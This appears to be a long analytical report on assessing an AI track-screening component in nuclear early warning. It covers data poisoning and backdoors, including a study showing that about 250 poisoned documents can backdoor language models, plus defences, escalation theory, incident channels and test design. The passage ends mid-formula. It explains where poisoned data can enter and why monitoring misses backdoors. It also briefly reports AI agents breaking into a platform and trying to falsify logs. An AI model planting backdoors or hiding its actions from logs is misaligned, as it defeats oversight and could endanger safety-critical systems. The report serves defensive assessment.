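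Keeping a warning component secret makes it harder to deceive, because outsiders can't try inputs on it and see how it labels them. But models trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, so an input that deceives one often deceives another. An assessor can count secrecy as an obstacle to an attacker but should not assume it rules out deception.

Poisoning a model's training data can make the model less accurate overall, which ordinary performance figures usually reveal. It can also change the result for a few chosen cases, or create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored component could pass every test that didn't include the trigger.

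Retraining is the usual remedy for distribution shift, but it can let in poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it because the plant's normal signals drift, and an attacker who influences the new data can train it to miss a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on a virus-sharing service, both of which depended on models that kept learning from new submissions. If engineers retrained the track-screening component on recent tracks every month, they would need to scrutinize each month's data as closely as the original training set.

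**Compromised suppliers.** A military network with no internet connection still receives software and equipment from outside. Wehsener and colleagues cite the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges as evidence that this isolation can fail, and the 2020 SolarWinds hack as an example of the threat to contractors. They recommend that owners of nuclear command systems "assume breach", or plan as if an intruder were already inside.

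**Manipulated text.** The track-screening component reads no prose, so manipulated text cannot affect its model directly. But it does receive a list of launches that other states have announced. If a language model compiled that list, a manipulated document could cause the language model to add or drop an entry, and the component could then give a wrong label even though its sensors and its own model worked correctly. A manipulated document could also distort a language model's summary of intelligence for a conference.

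**Denial of data.** The NIST list of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues leaves attacks on the computers and links around a model to ordinary cybersecurity classifications, so an assessor who used only that list could overlook a jammed satellite link. The component needs five readings to label a track. If only three arrive, it cannot produce a label, and the crew may mistake the empty screen for an all-clear.

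AI also helps attackers. In 2021 Hruby and Miller reported that experts did not think attackers were yet using AI successfully to learn and improve their methods. That judgement is out of date, because by 2026 AI agents could carry out much of a computer intrusion themselves. Older estimates of the skill and time needed to break into a supplier are therefore probably too high.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

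*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as models and their training sets grew. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

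The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all to allow for chance and for different amounts of clean text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised a measure of the text's unpredictability by 50, and in the poisoned models the increase exceeded 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

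The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the backdoor worked. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

The study has limits that matter for a military user. The researchers tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get documents into the training data.

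A closed military system makes that last step harder, but how much harder depends on where the model came from. If a defence ministry adapts a commercial language model on a classified network, the model has already learned from public web pages that anyone could have altered. If the ministry builds its own training set, an attacker would need access to an insider, a contractor or one of the data sources.

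The figure of 250 doesn't transfer to the track-screening component, because the study tested a different kind of model, not one that sorts infrared tracks. The more useful finding is that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage, so an assessor shouldn't assume that 100,000 sound tracks would cancel the effect of a few hundred corrupted ones. A warning model may also get all its simulated attacks from one or two simulators, so a single corrupted simulator could affect every attack the model has learned from.

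### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the data and could examine the model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cautions that such results don't necessarily show how well the attacks would work in real military operations. A real attacker would have less access, but one with a state's resources could spend far longer on a single target.

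DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness aims to reduce this uncertainty. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, says that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". It explains that much earlier work dealt with natural distribution shift, while researchers tested deliberate attacks mainly in simulations or carefully controlled settings. SABER aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

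DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) restricts the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that distinguish between classes of input. It excludes language models, so the programme does not help with assessing one that prepares briefings. It does cover tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs. The track-screening component is also a discriminative model, so SABER's methods could help its assessor. The results would transfer less well, because an attacker who can alter the scene may be metres from a vehicle's camera, whereas a warning satellite detects hot exhaust from thousands of kilometres away.

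### Defences and their limits

Modern cryptography often relies on mathematical proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so engineers generally adopt a defence because it has worked so far.

**Data provenance** is a record of where each training example came from and who has handled it. With a digital fingerprint for every file, engineers can detect later changes and remove everything from a suspect source. The record can't show that a track was genuine when it first arrived. Some attacks use correctly labeled examples, so checking the labels won't find them. Programs that search training data for odd examples are less effective against a small, careful attack than against one that corrupts a lot of the data.

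**Input checks** reject data that look wrong, such as a track that accelerates faster than any rocket could. They can catch broken sensors and crude deception, but their record against determined attackers is poor. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting deceptive inputs, and another in which researchers defeated 13 proposed defences by tailoring an attack to each one. A contractor's report of success against only well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a check would stop an attack designed to beat it.

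Three methods of strengthening the model have held up better. Adversarial training adds deceptive examples with their correct labels to the training data, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many slightly altered copies of an input. For some inputs, it can guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter the label. Formal verification mathematically proves that a network resists such changes, but it requires too much computation for large networks.

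The loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be serious. If the training reduced the component's accuracy on ordinary tracks from 99 to 97 per cent, a crew that received 100 tracks a day would see about three wrong labels a day instead of one. The owners would be accepting two extra errors a day to protect against an attack that might never come.

**Diverse models** help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a deceptive track has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of two models. If the chances are independent, it fools both 4 per cent of the time. If the models were trained on the same tracks, and a track that fools one has a 60 per cent chance of fooling the other, it fools both 12 per cent of the time. A second model that uses the same infrared data is therefore a weaker safeguard than a radar, which an attacker would have to deceive by other physical means. Raising the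 alarm when either model labels a track as an attack also adds false alarms. If each model mislabelled 10 of the 950 harmless tracks, the pair would produce up to 20 false alarms.

Monitoring the component in service is far better at detecting a rise in false alarms than a failure to recognise attacks. Harmless tracks arrive every day, so a rise from one false alarm a day to three would be obvious within a week or two. If the component lost its ability to recognise missiles, the logs would look the same, because there would be no attacks to miss. Engineers can partly compensate by regularly running stored recordings of test launches through a separate copy of the component. This would detect a general decline, but not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the recordings.

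Searching a finished model for a backdoor is also unreliable. Most methods look for fixed triggers in image classifiers, and one of the more general ones involves training thousands of extra models for comparison. Without some assumption about the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

### When the crew doubts a sound component

An attacker may be able to cause missed attacks without defeating any of these defences, by making the crew fear sabotage. If the component correctly labels all 50 attacks in the trial set but the crew rejects 10 of those labels, the crew misses 10 attacks. Corrupting the model so that it missed 10 attacks would have the same effect but would probably be much harder.

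Players in the 2023 crisis exercise by Wehsener and colleagues repeatedly asked how they could be certain that nobody had poisoned their data, especially when they depended on one system that merged several data streams. They worried that leaders might mistrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. The exercise did not measure how far reliance on the system would fall.

The doubt can be entirely rational. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm had a likelihood ratio of 990, because it sounded in 99 per cent of attacks and on only 1 in 1,000 days without one. Now suppose the crew believes there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder controls the alarm, and that such an intruder would have a 50 per cent chance of setting it off today. The chance of an alarm without an attack becomes

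0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

and the likelihood ratio falls to about 165. At a 10 per cent suspicion, it falls to about 19. Nothing in the satellite or the model has changed.

A more accurate model would barely help if an intruder is suspected. If engineers cut the ordinary false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 days, the likelihood ratio without any suspicion would rise tenfold to 9,900. With a 1 per cent suspicion of an intruder, it would be only about 194, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the intruder. The absence of an alarm would also be less reassuring. If the same intruder would suppress the alarm in a real attack, the chance of missing an attack roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent.

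The crew therefore needs a quick way to reduce its suspicion of the component. The most direct way is to check sensor data that bypass the component, since an intruder in the component may not have access to those data. Operators could also compare the running software's fingerprint with that of a protected copy, and test the software on stored tracks with known answers. Both checks could miss a backdoor that was there from the start. Some players in the exercise suggested going back to the last trusted dataset after a suspected breach, though they asked whether that was technically feasible. It would require knowing when the corruption began, and retraining could take far longer than a crisis allows.

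The owners' security warnings can also create the doubt an attacker wants. A notice of only a "possible compromise of the warning system" may lead the crew to doubt every label. The crew has a reason to keep using the component if the notice specifies that an intruder reached a maintenance computer, and that the track data and the model's files still match their protected copies. The investigators may not know that much in the first hour, and a rival government may have to judge the same intrusion with even less information.

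## Judging how states will interpret an attack on the component

Suppose that during a crisis, engineers find an unfamiliar program on a computer that supplies the track-screening component with satellite data. The program has copied some files, and the component has crashed twice. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Fault: a bad update caused the crashes, and a contractor left the program behind.
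- Spying: a rival's intelligence service wanted the files and crashed the component by accident.
- Support for conventional war: the rival wants to hide non-nuclear missiles from the satellites.
- Preparation for a nuclear strike: the rival wants the warning crew to see nothing.

In all three kinds of hostile operation, an intruder first has to get in, map the network and keep its access. A program that can copy a file can often corrupt it too, and the intruder may not yet have decided how to use the program. The engineers could therefore learn exactly how the intruder got in without learning its purpose.

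An AI agent could also break in without orders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If such an agent reached a warning computer, the victim would see a skilled intruder covering its tracks, as it would in a military operation.

### How the interpretation changes the response

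| Victim's response | Reason for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the labels | Someone may have altered the data | The crew rejects a correct warning |
| Switch the component off | It may be faulty or compromised | The crew loses its earliest warning and has to wait for radar |
| Raise the alert | A strike may be coming | The rival sees the preparations and fears a strike itself |
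| Delegate launch authority | The leaders may soon be dead or out of contact | More people are able to launch by mistake |
| Automate further | People may be too slow or cut off | A machine acts on data that the intruder may control |

A response that suits one explanation can be harmful under another. Switching off a component is sensible if it is faulty, but if an intruder is preparing a strike, it leaves the victim unable to see the attack coming. A state that fears for its chain of command may even want to automate further, odd as that is after a computer has been hacked, for the same reason the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which was to ensure retaliation if a strike killed its leaders.

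These responses can also combine. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) describes how fear of cyberattack could lead a state to put its forces on alert and delegate control to the units that hold the weapons. With so little room for error, even an attack that slightly degraded a weapon or command system could then cause an accidental launch.

### Acton's entanglement argument

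James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the best-known account of how a conventional war could produce such a misreading in his 2018 article *Escalation Through Entanglement*. Entanglement means that the same systems serve nuclear and non-nuclear operations, or that nuclear systems are exposed to non-nuclear attack. His argument has four steps:

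1. Satellites, radars and communication links that serve nuclear forces also help to fight conventional wars.
2. In a conventional war, each side therefore has strong military reasons to attack the other's.
3. As the war goes on, the nuclear command systems of one or both sides could become severely degraded, even if nobody set out to degrade them.
4. The victim may conclude that its rival is preparing a nuclear strike, or fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and escalate first.

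Schneider quotes Acton's warning that scholars had scarcely considered since the Cold War that Chinese or Russian strikes on American systems could be escalatory. They had worried about escalation from American strikes on Chinese or Russian systems.

In a 2020 article, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton added three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack. Malicious software could spread by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones. Or the state could blame the wrong country for a third party's operation.

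The track-screening component is exposed to all of these. Its satellites would also detect large conventional missiles, so a rival about to fire some has a reason to interfere with the component. Entanglement therefore gives a rival more reasons to attack the warning system, but because the victim knows this, it also gives the victim a less frightening explanation for an attack. Acton's argument establishes a strong incentive for the first three steps, while the fourth depends on how leaders weigh the explanations.

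### The shape of the network

Schneider argues that earlier writers overlooked how a state's networks are built. In a network with a few large hubs, such as data-processing centres, losing one hub can bring down the whole network. A network of many small nodes joined by several routes can lose many of them and still work. States sometimes choose hubs anyway because they are cheaper, faster and easier to control.

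She combines this difference with entanglement to predict which danger is greatest:

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Whether a rival attacks deliberately depends on how confident it is that the attack will work. Suppose that it has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into any one processing centre (all the figures in this section are invented). If all the warning data pass through one centre, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of blinding the victim. If there are three centres that each need a separate break-in, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, which is too low to rely on when starting a nuclear war.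 If all three run the same software with the same flaw, the chance rises most of the way back to 30 per cent.

For missile warning, this means attacks on single satellites or radars matter less than they once did, because other sensors can fill the gap. Schneider thinks AI can help by keeping the overall picture usable when some sensors are down. The centres that merge the data become the weak point. She worries most about attacks that alter the data there rather than cut it off, because operators who don't understand the algorithm may stop trusting anything it produces.

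Her table lists hypotheses, and there are no attacks on real nuclear networks to test them against. She also describes data manipulation as the most likely "and therefore most dangerous" kind of attack, but the most likely attack isn't necessarily the most dangerous. An attack on a command centre is much harder, but she says it would create the greatest incentive for deliberate nuclear use. An assessor should estimate separately how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.

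### AI and thresholds that only one side sees

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's act crosses a rival's threshold without the state intending to escalate. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, stresses that the state crossing the threshold may consider its own act harmless. Nearly all states would agree that a nuclear response to a small conventional clash is escalation, but they might disagree about other acts. One of Johnson's examples is spying on command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

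Johnson takes his framework from the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three main causes of inadvertent escalation. One is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. Another is the fog of war, the confusion in gathering and passing on information during a conflict. The third is a military strategy that favours attack. Johnson argues that AI could worsen these problems by speeding up action and reaction, which leaves less time to back down, and by giving states more ways to misjudge how far a rival has escalated.

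He connects the security dilemma to a "capability/vulnerability paradox". A new capability makes a state depend on a resource, and that dependence gives its rival a reason to strike the resource first. If the track-screening component gave commanders three extra minutes of warning, they might build their plans around those minutes. Losing the component would then leave them worse off than if they had never had it, and the rival would have more to gain from attacking it.

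Johnson also describes a "false flag" operation, in which a third party attacks a state's NC3 while posing as someone else. The victim mistakes the attack for the start of a pre-emptive strike by its main rival and retaliates against that rival. Analysts call this catalytic escalation. Better attribution would help, but not if the investigation takes days and the state has to decide within minutes.

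Much of this would hold for any fast, complicated software. An AI component mainly adds doubt among the crew about whether a strange label comes from an unusual track, a poor model or tampering. Johnson gives reasons to expect trouble but does not estimate how often it would occur. AI that helped a crew sort out conflicting data would reduce the fog of war.

### The case for restraint

Empirical studies of cyber operations are much less alarming. Schneider reviews research on large collections of cases, cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames and surveys. These studies found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises, and in some cases the operations may have calmed a crisis. Scholars have offered several explanations. The physical effects of cyberattacks are usually limited and often temporary, and attackers find it hard to gain and maintain access. Cyberattacks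 may also provoke less emotion than more visible uses of force, and states may hesitate to attack networks when civilian and military systems depend on each other.

That last explanation, which treats shared systems as a source of safety, is compatible with Acton's argument. Shared systems may deter a state from attacking, but once an attack has happened, they make its purpose harder to judge. In a conventional war between nuclear powers, the military value of blinding the enemy could easily outweigh this deterrent effect.

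The difficulty of maintaining access fits Schneider's argument, since a state can hardly base a first strike on access that a routine software update might cut off. It is less relevant to accidents, which can happen without a confident attacker. The evidence on emotion weakens Johnson's account more directly, because that account relies heavily on fear. But people in those studies generally knew they were dealing with a cyberattack, whereas a warning crew might see only a blank screen or an incoming missile.

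The main weakness of the case for restraint is that it relies on attacks on targets such as power grids and uranium centrifuges, not early-warning systems. There is no publicly known case of one nuclear power disabling another's warning system during a war between them. The record supports a low estimate of the risk from ordinary cyber operations, but it doesn't show what leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

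### The wargames on cyber weaknesses

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tried to fill this gap with a wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The 580 players worked in groups as the leaders of a state in a crisis with another nuclear power. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber exploit, which gave it a way into the rival's NC3, and whether its own NC3 had a cyber vulnerability.

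They compared three predictions. The first was that uncertainty about a new technology might lead players to strike first, and the second was that it might make them cautious. The third was that certainty might be the danger, because players who were sure their exploit would work would use it to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

Fear of their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The larger danger was overconfidence in an exploit, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable groups also leaned towards delegating launch authority in advance or automating it, a smaller but still worrying effect.

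These results are evidence against the simplest version of the entanglement argument, in which a frightened victim quickly launches, but they support a slower version, in which the victim changes how it controls its weapons and a later accident causes the harm. Schneider adds in her 2026 article that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities. The victim's standing orders after an intrusion therefore matter to an assessor at least as much as its first reaction.

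As is usual in wargames, players risked nothing, and most people who join one have never had to make such a decision. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between groups of players could explain part of the results. Players also didn't have to judge the output of a learned warning model.

Even a large wargame measures rare choices poorly. If none of 100 groups launched first in some condition, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, which would be alarming for a decision to start a nuclear war.

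### Working out what a double failure means

Suppose that in a crisis the track-screening component and a radar's data link fail within minutes of each other. Before the failures, analysts gave a 90 per cent chance that nothing hostile was under way and any failure would be an ordinary fault. They gave a 9 per cent chance that the rival was running a conventional operation against these warning systems and a 1 per cent chance that it was preparing a nuclear strike. To apply Bayes' rule, the analysts multiply each prior by the chance of a double failure under that explanation, then divide each product by the sum of all three.

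| Explanation | Prior | Chance that both systems fail | Product | Probability after the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 26% |
| Conventional operation | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 51% |
| Strike preparation | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 23% |

The products add up to 0.035, so the probability of strike preparation is 0.008 / 0.035, or about 23 per cent. That is up from 1 per cent, but a conventional operation is still more than twice as likely. Leaders who reasoned only that "an enemy about to strike would do exactly this" would be relying on the 0.80 and ignoring the initial probability of 0.01.

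The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. On a quiet day, with priors of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, the probability that the same double failure was a fault would be about 97 per cent. If both systems used the same faulty software, so that ordinary faults disabled them together 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the probability of strike preparation during the crisis would fall from 23 to 11 per cent. An engineer who knows which parts the two systems share may therefore be as useful in judging the failure as an expert on the rival's intentions.

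The table omits spying. If analysts had given it a prior of 0.10, lowering the fault's prior from 0.90 to 0.80, and assumed that spying would accidentally crash both systems 5 per cent of the time, the probability of spying after such a crash would be about 13 per cent. The probability of strike preparation would fall to about 21 per cent.

Further evidence could distinguish between the three original explanations. The next table starts from the probabilities above (26, 51 and 23 per cent) and adds one clue at a time. The three likelihoods are the chances of seeing the clue if the cause is a fault, a conventional operation or strike preparation, in that order.

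| Clue | Likelihoods | Fault | Conventional | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems received the same update that night | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| The same hostile program turns up in ordinary air-defence computers | 0.01, 0.60, 0.40 | 1% | 77% | 23% |
| The rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers leave their bases | 0.10, 0.30, 0.90 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| The rival's nuclear forces stay at their usual readiness | 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 | 38% | 59% | 4% |

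Finding a hostile program almost rules out a fault. But it doesn't change the probability of preparation for a nuclear strike, because an attacker conducting a conventional operation would also use such a program. Evidence from outside the computer does more to distinguish between the two.

Some clues also take longer to collect than others. Staff could check the update record in minutes, but searching the air-defence network might take days. The rival can also hide some clues. If a state planning a strike had a 50 per cent chance of making its forces look normal, seeing them at their usual readiness would reduce the probability of a strike only to 16 per cent, not 4.

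If the probability of a real strike is 23 per cent, the rule used earlier to set the alarm threshold justifies any precaution for which ignoring a real strike would be at least 3.4 times as bad as acting needlessly. Many precautions meet this test, including starting bomber engines. But the calculation leaves out how a rival might interpret these precautions if it saw them.

### What the attacker expects and sees

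A commander who orders a cyber operation against conventional air defences knows that its purpose is limited, and can easily assume that the victim will know this too. The attacker may not even realise that the targeted computer also handles missile warnings. Explaining the operation to the victim in advance would ruin it, and explaining it afterwards would reveal how the attacker got in.

The attacker then has to interpret the response. Suppose it thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the victim was planning to use nuclear weapons first. It now sees the victim's bombers go on alert, which it would expect 90 per cent of the time if such a plan existed. If the attacker believes that its intrusion went unnoticed, an alert for any other reason looks unlikely, say 5 per cent. The probability of a planned first use then rises to

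(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

But if the attacker recognises that its own intrusion had a 50 per cent chance of causing a precautionary alert, the probability is only about 3.5 per cent. The attacker may still mistake an unsurprising reaction to its own operation for a serious warning, because cyber operations are so secret that the officers who watch the bombers may never have heard of the intrusion.

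An attacker that believes it has blinded the victim's warning system may expect no response and become bolder, as the overconfident players did in the wargame. But it may be wrong, because the victim may have quietly switched to another system. An assessor who sees only the victim's side should at least ask which of the victim's defensive measures a rival could observe, and how they would look to someone who didn't know about the intrusion.

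### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

If satellites, data links and computers were used only for nuclear warning, a conventional campaign would have less reason to attack them. Suppose this separation cut the chance of a conventional operation disabling both systems from 20 to 2 per cent. The products in the example would become 0.009, 0.0018 and 0.008. Double failures without a strike behind them would be 60 per cent rarer, a large gain. But if a double failure did happen, the probability of strike preparation would be 43 per cent instead of 23, because a conventional operation, previously the most likely explanation, would have become much less likely.

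Separation therefore makes scares rarer but more serious, and crews would need to know that. Schneider also warns in her table that a separate network with only a few hubs is the type most likely to tempt an attacker into a deliberate first strike, because the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting. She recommends either several overlapping centres, which is safer but costs the most, or strong protection for the few that exist. Even a wealthy state may balk at the cost of a second set of satellites, and separation would also deprive the component of any useful data it receives from conventional sensors.

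Separating only part of the system is much cheaper. The owners could leave the satellites shared but run the track-screening component on its own computers, with its own updates. A rival could still jam the satellites, but this would keep malicious software from spreading from a conventional network into the component.

### Forensic logs

A log of every update, login and change to the component would let investigators quickly check for a shared update, the most reassuring clue in the table. An intruder may alter ordinary logs, so the system should also write each entry to a separate device that can add records but not erase them. The device must also record entries from the neighbouring systems, because investigators need to compare the systems to find a common cause.

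Logs are much more useful for telling faults from intrusions than for working out an intruder's purpose. They may show that the intruder opened the files that control the alarm threshold, but a spy and a saboteur would both want to read those files. If the intruder changed the threshold, spying is unlikely, but the victim still has to choose between the two military explanations.

### Mutual restraint

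Two governments could promise not to break into each other's NC3 systems, but neither could inspect the other's hacking operations, and a hostile planner could use a list of forbidden computers to find targets. To be of much use, the promise would also have to cover spying, since the victim can't distinguish it from sabotage in time. Intelligence agencies would resist including spying because they most want to know about a rival's nuclear plans during a crisis.

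A promise could still change behaviour slightly. If officials took it seriously, a planner who wanted to attack an entangled satellite would have to justify the attack to someone senior. A state can also act alone by requiring its nuclear specialists to review any cyber operation that could reach a rival's warning system. This review requires no trust in the rival and addresses the attacker's most common mistake, which is not knowing what a target does.

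The three largest nuclear powers had no such agreement in November 2026. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that month that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

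### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

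In September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two governments' statements, neither of which defines an incident. The one difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed to establish a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By late November there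 was still no public sign that the channel was working. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi after the Shenzhen summit, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. If both sides kept to this, it would rule out the most extreme form of further automation after an attack. However, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

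Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

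The channel would be most useful if a company's AI agent broke into a warning computer without orders, because the government responsible would have a strong reason to say so. It would be less useful after a deliberate intrusion. A state preparing a strike would also call to say that the failure was an accident, so the victim could learn almost nothing from a bare denial.

A message would be more convincing if it gave away something the sender would need for a strike, such as a list of the computers it had entered and instructions for removing its program. If a state with no strike planned were ten times as likely to send such a message as a state preparing one, the message would cut the probability of strike preparation in the example from 23 to about 3 per cent. But the warning crew would have to receive it within minutes and be able to check it, and the two governments would need to have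 practised the exchange before a crisis. The channel also covers only two countries, so it would not help with a Russian operation. Nor would it help with a third party posing as one of the two countries, unless both agreed to compare evidence.

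## Testing the component and its crew

The owners can test the track-screening component and its crew before anyone relies on them, although nobody can rehearse how a rival government will interpret an intrusion. It makes sense to start with stored data, where mistakes do little harm, and finish with tests alongside the live warning system. The assessor should write down in advance which results would stop the process, because a team that has spent years on a component may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

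| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, which the model never saw in training | Ordinary errors and poor calibration | Anything absent from the archive | More errors than the owners' limits allow |
| Simulated rare events | Missed attacks by new missiles or from unusual places | Differences between the simulator and reality | A missed attack of a kind the component is supposed to detect |
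| Sensor loss | Errors when data are late, noisy or missing | Faults nobody thought to simulate | A breakdown that looks like an all-clear |
| Red-team attack | Ways to change, suppress or delay a label | Attacks the team lacked the time, skill or access to try | A cheap attack that neither the crew nor the monitoring notices |
| Crew trials on the real interface | Over-reliance, under-reliance and slow decisions | Behaviour in a real crisis | Crews do worse with the component than without it |
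| Silent running | False alarms on live data and clashes with other software | Missed attacks and effects on the crew | Too many false alarms, or any output that reaches the live system |

In silent running, the component receives live satellite data and logs its labels, but no operator sees them. Its connection should only carry data in, so that the test can't affect the working system. When NORAD tried to reproduce its June 1980 fault on the working system, it set off a second alert.

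Engineers can overestimate a model's accuracy if they divide the tracks at random between training and test sets. Two satellites that record the same launch produce very similar tracks, and if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is tested on a launch it was trained on. Engineers should keep all the tracks from a launch in the same set. They should also reserve the most recent year of data for testing, since in service the component will always work on data newer than its training set.

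A test set also becomes less useful each time engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of the component each miss 5 per cent of attacks, with independent errors. Any one version has about an 8 per cent chance of catching all 50 attacks in the trial set, but there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the engineers pick that version for its perfect score, which is mostly luck, they will still have a component that misses 5 per cent of attacks.

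The red team should know how the component's defences work, because attacks tailored to a defence have beaten many defences that stopped standard attacks. Its report should state how many people worked on the attack, for how long and with what access. Finding no successful attack is a much weaker result if three outsiders tried for two weeks than if people with the model's files tried for a year.

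If the engineers change the model after a failure, they have to restart the tests, because the old results came from the previous version.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the component has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

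(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 50 simulated attacks | About 6% missed |
| 60 crew trials | About 5% per trial |
| 365 days of silent running | About 0.8% a day |
| 3,000 trials | About 0.1% per trial |
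| 300,000 harmless tracks | About 0.001% per track |

With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the component missed none of the 50 attacks in the invented trial set. A component that misses 6 attacks in 100 could still produce this result. The true miss rate may be far lower, but 50 trials are too few to show it.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / *n*. One failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.16 per cent, and the testers would need about 4,700 trials with only that one failure to get back to 0.1 per cent. They must also decide the number of trials beforehand. If they continue until the figure looks good, the bound no longer holds with 95 per cent confidence.

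Silent running is slow for the same reason. To show that the chance of a false alarm on any day is below 1 in 1,000, the owners would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. They can save time by replaying archived data, provided that the satellites and their software have not changed much since it was recorded. Neither method provides evidence about missed attacks.

### Why simulated trials count for less

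A simulator can produce 3,000 attacks overnight, but they are seldom independent. If engineers take 100 basic scenarios and make 30 versions of each, with slightly different weather or launch times, a component that fails one version will probably fail many of the others. Let *k* be the number of versions per scenario and *r* the correlation between their results. The effective number of trials is roughly

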